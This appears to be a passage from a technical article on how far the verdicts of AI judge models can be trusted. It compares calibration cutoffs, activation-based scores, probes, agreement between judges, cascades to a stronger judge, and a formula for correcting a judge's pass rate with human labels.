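The guarantee also applies to the average error over many calibrations, while a developer normally calibrates once. With Skywork-Critic, a model trained to compare answers, the error on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% across splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from the limited size of the test half, but a single calibration could easily give an error of 12%.

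Badshah and colleagues suggest that about 200 labelled pairs give most of the benefit. With only 50, average errors were between 5.7% and 7.6%. These averages make SCOPE look safer than it is, because they evidently include runs where it accepted no verdicts, which the results list as having zero error.

Wrong calibration labels make SCOPE accept fewer verdicts. Flipping 5% of them cut the share of Qwen2.5-7B's MT-Bench verdicts that it accepted from 25% to 6%. A judge that is wrong 5.5% of the time appears to be wrong about 10% of the time when measured against such labels, so the cutoff has to be much stricter. For a criterion like overall quality, where people often disagree, a 10% error target may be impossible for any judge to meet.

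The tests also left out every pair that people had called a tie. Ties occur in use, and a judge that can answer only A or B is wrong on each one it accepts. Averaging should push the probabilities for many ties towards 0.5, but a developer needs ties in the labelled sample to find out how many the judge still accepts.

### Directions in the judge's activations

*VERA* skips the judge's output and reads its activations just before it writes the verdict. The method needs a set of judgments with known answers. Like the steering experiments on Gemma, it subtracts one average activation from another, but separately for each verdict:

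direction for A = mean activation when "A" was right − mean activation when "A" was wrong

B and ties have corresponding directions. A new verdict's score is the cosine similarity between the judge's current activation and the direction for that verdict. A high score means the activation points the way activations for correct verdicts tended to point. The score takes no extra call, but it requires access to the model's internals, so it works only with open models.

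The separate directions keep the score from partly measuring which verdict the judge gave instead of whether it was right. Suppose a judge returns A and B equally often and is right on 90% of its A verdicts but 50% of its B verdicts. Most of its correct verdicts are then A and most of its errors are B, so a single direction from wrong to right would partly separate B from A. With Qwen3-8B on MT-Bench's human judgments, the AUROC was 0.534 with a single direction and 0.712 with the separate directions.

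The main comparison used the same human judgments, with ties included, before and after the researchers trained the models to judge:

| Judge | Stated confidence | Token probability | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.572 | 0.636 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 0.532 | 0.732 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 0.595 | 0.710 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 0.532 | 0.735 | 0.736 |

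VERA had a clear lead with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and a smaller one with the 14-billion-parameter model. After training, token probability caught up with VERA, but stated confidence got worse, possibly because the models had learned to produce only a verdict. In an extreme case, Skywork-Critic's stated confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on all three of SCOPE's benchmarks.

VERA also has an advantage that the table doesn't show, because it learned its directions from labelled comparisons, while token probability used no labels. A developer with enough labels to find the directions may also have enough to fine-tune the judge, and would then get a similar signal from token probability without using the activations. Both models are small by current standards, so these results don't show whether a frontier judge's activations would add anything to its token probabilities.

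More calls did not make the stated confidence reliable. The untrained models also made three separate judgments and then combined them in a final one. Across these arrangements, the AUROC of the stated confidence on MT-Bench stayed between 0.533 and 0.566.

By December 2025, Radharapu and colleagues had already trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a judge's activations, to predict the probability that the judge's verdict is right. On JudgeBench, the probes had a lower calibration error than stated confidence for all eight judges, although the difference was negligible for GPT-OSS-20B. A probe gives a probability that a developer can read directly, while VERA's score only ranks verdicts.

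### When several judges agree

Measuring agreement between judges requires no access to a model's internals. Intuitively, two judges who choose the same essay are more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Shared errors can make two judges agree more often while making their shared verdicts less reliable. Suppose each judge is right on 80% of pairs and must choose A or B, so they agree whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%. They agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of those shared verdicts are right. If they have more errors in common and are both wrong on 12% of pairs, they agree on 84%, but only 86% of the shared verdicts are right.

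Real judges are closer to the second case. PRIMEAPE's judges often made the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested for shared errors using the most confident mistakes of JEV, the cheap service that returns only probabilities, taking 12 from each of seven sets of graded criteria. Three language-model judges marked the same 84 items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. Independent errors would have given 50.3%. For a second specialised judge, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

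Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the labels. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those. But more expensive models from the same three vendors repeated 94.8% of JEV's confident errors, so a stronger second judge isn't necessarily more independent.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four judges looked for the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. The GPT-6 judges and the older OpenAI models split into two groups. One group tended to pick early steps, while the other picked late ones or declined to answer. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is correct, and the result of a majority vote depends on how many judges come from each group.

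### When one judge agrees with itself

Repeated runs of one judge have even more in common. On JudgeBench, they were nearly unanimous on both right and wrong verdicts. In five of six cases in SCOPE's tests with two Qwen judges, agreement among five runs ranked verdicts no better than chance.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited this signal on a larger scale, though its models answered exam questions with known answers rather than judging anything. Fifty-three people on a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 in total. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

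Agreement among a model's answers is useful only if it is sometimes low. GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, and selecting the cases with high agreement barely helped because its answers agreed in almost all of them. The smaller, weaker GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 42% of all cases and 28% of those with high agreement.

Part of that agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's majority vote chose the option with the same content across orders for only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Ten runs of a pairwise judge in one order are therefore less informative than a few runs in each order.

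Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 of the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15, and on ten of those they picked the same wrong option, about twice as often as expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 picked the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both missed, too few to rule out chance. A few questions may have a wrong answer key, which would look exactly like a shared error.

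Newer models show that agreement can be informative and still leave most errors undetected. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put finance questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in several versions, for example reworded, translated or with the options reordered. Despite the title, these models were answering questions too. Their results give the following error rates:

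| Consistency across versions | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. But 90% of the cases were consistent, so 60% of all errors were among them. A developer who reviewed only the inconsistent answers would check 10% of the cases and catch 40% of the errors. That is efficient, but it doesn't show that the other answers are correct. Raising the cutoff wouldn't help much, because in 78% of the consistent errors the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

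A second model caught fewer of these errors than it would have if the two models' errors were independent. Both models were wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared cases, compared with an expected total of about 45. Part of the excess arises because some questions are hard for everyone, but the shared errors are a problem for a developer who relies on agreement, whatever their cause.

### Passing doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge

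In a cascade, a cheap judge keeps its confident verdicts and passes the others to an expensive one. Shared errors seem to undermine this arrangement, but the evidence is mixed, mostly because researchers have given cascades two different goals.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether a cascade could be more accurate than the best single judge. With JEV first and one of the three cheaper language models second, the gain was never more than 2.7 points, even with cutoffs chosen in hindsight. A cascade can beat its second judge only on verdicts that the first judge keeps and gets right but the second would have gotten wrong, and there were few of these.

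Li and colleagues wanted to match GPT-6 for less money. With a cutoff fixed in advance, their cascade sent 31% of 1,610 new pairs from JEV to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. Errors that JEV shares with GPT-6 don't matter for this goal, because GPT-6 alone would have made them too. On the 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%.

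Both results can be true. A cascade is a good way to cut the cost of a judge that a developer already trusts, but only people can find the errors that both judges make.

JEV's confidence was also less reliable on answers written to mislead. Its AUROC was 0.76 on RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 0.84 where the styles matched. The labelled sample should include some of the essays on the 1929 crash, because they resemble these pairs.

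### Moving a cutoff or correction to another task

A confidence correction that works on an easy set can fail on a hard one. Badshah and colleagues tested this directly for cutoffs. They set each one on one benchmark for a 10% error rate and applied it to another:

| Judge | Set on RewardBench, used on MT-Bench | Set on RewardBench, used on Chatbot Arena | Set on MT-Bench, used on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
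| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 14.9% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18.3% | 18.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.3% | 20.3% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.9% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Cutoffs set on an easier benchmark and applied to a harder one let through up to twice as many errors as intended. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-70B could accept nearly all its verdicts and stay within the 10% error limit. The same cutoff accepted 92% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, where a cutoff set on MT-Bench itself would have accepted 55%. Cutoffs set on a harder benchmark and applied to an easier one kept errors within the limit but rejected more verdicts than necessary. Between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are about equally hard, error rates stayed between 7.9% and 12.2%.

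The linear probes test a learned confidence: Radharapu and colleagues trained them to output a probability, using one collection of human preferences and checkable answers, then applied them unchanged to other data. For all eight judges, the probes did better than stated confidence on JudgeBench but worse on the easier RewardBench. For the 8-billion-parameter J1 judge, the probe's calibration error on RewardBench was 0.190, against 0.007 for stated confidence. That judge was right 84% of the time there, so if the probe's confidence was consistently too low, it averaged only about 65%.

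Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative and see this as an advantage where a false alarm does less harm than a missed error, which is fair for some uses. But their conservatism also means that the probes, like the cutoffs, partly learned how hard their training pairs were.

Ranking should transfer to new tasks better than calibration does, and VERA's results partly support this. With the trained Qwen3-8B, directions from the original training data had AUROCs of 0.732 on MT-Bench, 0.760 on RewardBench 2, 0.616 on JudgeBench and only 0.565 on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Token probability was about as weak on LLMBar, at 0.576.

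New directions fitted on LLMBar's own labels reached 0.745. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best layer using the same pairs, but the gap is large. The judge's activations apparently differed between right and wrong verdicts on these misleading pairs, but in a different way than on ordinary pairs.

The remedy is to label some cases from each new task. Li and colleagues did this for two new sets of pairs, with 100 labels each. JEV alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points on these pairs, so the cascade sent 74% of them to GPT-6. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly and cost a quarter less than using GPT-6 alone.

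They also chose the cutoff cautiously, using the lower end of the confidence interval for the cascade's accuracy rather than the measured accuracy itself. With about 100 labels, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

Often a developer only needs to know what share of a model's answers is good, not which verdicts are wrong. A judge's raw pass rate is a biased estimate of that share, but the developer can correct it with human labels, without any confidence score.

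The correction needs the judge's accuracy on truly good answers, q₁, and on truly bad ones, q₀. If a share g of the answers is good, the judge passes q₁ of those and wrongly passes 1 − q₀ of the others, so the raw pass rate is

p = g × q₁ + (1 − g) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for g gives the corrected estimate:

g = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge checks whether essays address their topic. It passes 90% of the essays that do and rejects 70% of those that don't, and it passes 60% of a new batch. The corrected share of on-topic essays in the batch is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. We can check this with a batch of 100 essays, 50 of them on topic. The judge passes 45 of the 50 on-topic essays and 15 of the 50 off-topic ones, for a total of 60.

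A less accurate judge makes the denominator smaller, which magnifies errors in the raw pass rate. Dividing by 0.6 turns an error of three points in that rate into five points in the estimate. If q₀ + q₁ is 1, the judge passes good and bad essays equally often and the formula gives no estimate. The result can also fall outside the possible range. For example, a raw pass rate of 25% would give −8% here, so at least one of the inputs would have to be wrong.

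Uncertainty about q₀ and q₁ usually matters more than uncertainty about p. If the two accuracies come from 50 good and 50 bad human-labelled essays, and the pass rate comes from 1,000 judge verdicts, the corrected estimate of 50% has a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. If the 100 labelled essays were a random sample of the batch, the developer could estimate the share of good essays from those labels alone, with a margin of only 10 points.

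In that case, the developer can make better use of the judge by estimating the share of good essays separately for those it passed and those it rejected. In such a sample, the developer would expect 45 of the 60 passed essays to be good (75%) and five of the 40 rejected ones (12.5%). Weighting these rates by the shares of the whole batch that the judge passed and rejected gives 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5 again, with a margin of error of about eight points.

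These rates depend on how many essays in the batch are good, so they can't be reused for a new model that writes better or worse ones. The formula with q₀ and q₁ allows the share of good essays to change, as long as the judge's accuracy on good essays and its accuracy on bad essays both stay the same.

That condition can fail in the same way as a borrowed cutoff. Suppose the new model's off-topic essays are more polished, and the judge now rejects only half of them. If half the essays are still on topic, the judge passes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. With the old q₀ of 0.7, the corrected estimate is 0.4 / 0.6 = 67%, so the model seems to have improved by 17 points even though its topic adherence hasn't changed. A few dozen new labels on off-topic essays would reveal the drop in q₀.
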